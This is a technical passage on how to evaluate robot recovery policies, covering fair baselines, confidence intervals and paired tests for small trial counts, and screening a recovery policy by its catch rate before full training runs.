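A recovery system often uses data that the base policy never saw. If the system is compared only with the original base policy, an improvement may come from the extra data rather than the recovery method. A fair test also includes a base policy retrained on the same data.

Sun and Song made this comparison in simulation, where retraining on successful runs achieved more than half of LPB's average gain. Their physical trials compared LPB only with the original policy. In the belt task, the extra runs and test runs began from varied robot poses, but the demonstrations did not, so retraining on the successful extra runs might have closed much of the gap between the original policy and LPB. The physical trials therefore show that using the extra data with LPB was better than not using it, but they don't show whether LPB was the best use for it.

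Reichlin and colleagues' exploratory trajectories can't train the base policy directly because they show the arm moving around the workspace, not performing the task. A fair comparison would spend the same recording time on more demonstrations for the base policy. The 1,741 exploratory steps took as long as about 38 average demonstrations, so the base policy would train on about 158 demonstrations instead of 120.

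Gao and colleagues trained their recovery policy on the same demonstrations as the base policy, so their comparison is fair in that respect. But their system also had an object model and a pose estimator. Comparing it with a base policy that also received the estimated pose would help show how much of the gain came from this information.

A builder with enough time can test the original and retrained policies, each with and without recovery. If recovery no longer helps the retrained policy, the robot doesn't need it for the tested disturbances. Kieto proposes a related comparison for the driving test. It compares policies trained without varied starting poses, with small variations, and with deliberate recovery demonstrations.

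### What 20 or 40 trials can show

Physical tests usually consist of only 10 to 60 trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on comparing robot policies. With so few trials, the measured success rate can be far from the rate that thousands of trials would give.

The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates. For a measured rate p in n trials, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

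where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Unlike the simplest textbook formula, it never goes below 0% or above 100%, and it still works when every trial succeeds.

| Result | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| YuMi grasp, base policy | 5 of 20 | 11–47% |
| YuMi grasp, with recovery | 14 of 20 | 48–85% |
| YuMi whole task, with recovery | 11 of 20 | 34–74% |
| Belt task, base policy | 22 of 40 | 40–69% |
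| Belt task, LPB | 30 of 40 | 60–86% |

The two intervals for grasping don't overlap, so that gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that recovery helps complete the whole task is weaker. The base policy completed 5 of 20 runs, and its interval of 11–47% overlaps the interval of 34–74% with recovery.

Small samples are even less informative about rare harm. If no collisions happen in 20 runs, the interval for the collision rate still extends to 16%, and if none happen in 40 runs, it extends to 9%.

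The belt intervals overlap, but this doesn't mean that the policies are equally good. Both policies faced the same 40 starts, and separate intervals ignore that. McNemar's test uses the matching by counting only the starts where one policy succeeded and the other failed. If the policies were equally good, each such start would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. Let b be the number that favour LPB and c the number that favour the base policy. When b is larger than c, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

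p = 2 Σ C(b + c, i) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to c and C(b + c, i) is the number of ways to choose i starts from b + c.

The totals of 22 and 30 determine that b − c is 8, but they don't determine b or c individually. The table shows how much the result depends on the values of b and c.

| Only LPB succeeded | Only the base policy succeeded | p |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.039 |
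| 11 | 3 | 0.057 |
| 18 | 10 | 0.185 |

The same success rates can therefore be strong or weak evidence. Anyone who publishes such a test should list both outcomes for every start, which takes one small table.

RoboRecover's results show the benefit of comparing policies on the same cases. The separate intervals for π0.5 (59.2–69.5%) and Fast-WAM (47.8–60.1%) overlap slightly, but the interval for their matched difference (2.4–18.3 percentage points) excludes zero.

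*Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics* (2026) describes how to calculate such an interval with a paired bootstrap. A program randomly draws N starts from the N in the test, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the policies on those starts. It does this 4,000 times, and the interval is the range of differences left after discarding the lowest and highest 2.5%. Each draw uses the same starts for both policies, so a hard start counts against both.

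The number of trials needed to compare two policies depends on how often one succeeds and the other fails from the same start. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives 57 matched pairs for detecting a difference of 20 percentage points. That agrees with the standard formula if the outcomes differ on 30% of starts and the builder accepts a 20% chance of missing a real difference. If they differ on 40%, the formula gives 77 pairs. Without matching, detecting a difference between true success rates of 55% and 75% would take about 89 runs of each policy.

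All these calculations assume that trials are independent. *Physical AI* warns that trials can be correlated through a shared setup or operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Twenty pushes from one cup position are weaker evidence than one push from each of 20 positions. Li and colleagues' 200 RoboTwin test cases come from 183 runs, so they resample whole runs to calculate their intervals.

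The builder should also fix the number of trials in advance, because checking after every run and stopping at the first favourable result makes chance differences look real. Sequential tests let researchers check as they go by setting stricter limits. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test for comparisons of 10 to 50 trials that needed up to 32% fewer trials for the same reliability.

### Screening a recovery policy before the full test

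Before spending days on complete runs, a builder can test the recovery policy alone, in the states where it would take over. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) tested a recovery policy this way on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot. The policy was meant to reduce falls while the robot learned to walk, and it took control whenever the body's height or tilt left a safe range.

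Each candidate recovery policy was first tested from 200 saved states, recorded at the moment a walker running without help left the safe range. Without help, the robot fell from 88–97% of such states, usually within 15 to 20 steps. A candidate's catch rate was the share of the saved states from which it returned the robot to the safe range before a fall. Each candidate was then used in full training runs of eight million steps.

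| Recovery policy | Catch rate | Average falls per training run |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37,954 |
| Best candidate | 97% | 9,634 |
| Middle candidate | 72% | 120,080 |
| Weakest candidate | 58% | 115,608 |

The best candidate reduced falls by a factor of nearly four, while each of the others led to about three times as many falls as using no recovery policy. The candidates' catch rates predicted this outcome, but the rewards they earned in their own training did not. A recovery policy that saves the robot in most emergencies can still do harm, because it also takes control away from the policy that is learning to walk.

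One likely reason for the difference is that the recovery policies were trained from random postures, which can differ from those of a walker losing its balance. Recovery also depends on which policy was controlling the robot before the takeover. On the four-legged Ant, the same recovery policy prevented a fall in 91% of takeovers from one learned policy and 70% from another. The builder should therefore collect test states using the base policy that the robot will use.

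The catch rate doesn't measure whether recovery starts when it should. With an earlier, badly scaled trigger, the robot fell at least 33,000 times per run even with the candidate that had a 97% catch rate. Across the runs with that trigger, 61% of falls happened in episodes where recovery never started. The evidence for the screen also comes from only three candidates on one simulated robot, and from falls during learning rather than during use of a finished policy. It doesn't show what catch rate between 72% and 97% is good enough.

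To test recovery on a real arm, the builder can switch recovery off, disturb the arm while the base policy runs, and save the scene whenever the detector crosses its threshold. The test set is the saved states from which the base policy then fails. The builder recreates each one, runs the recovery policy alone, and counts the returns to in-distribution states. With 30 states, 29 returns would give a confidence interval of 83–99% for the success rate, and 22 returns would give 56–86%, so 30 is about the fewest that can separate a very good recovery policy from a mediocre one. For a walking robot, simulation is better because the robot falls each time recovery fails.
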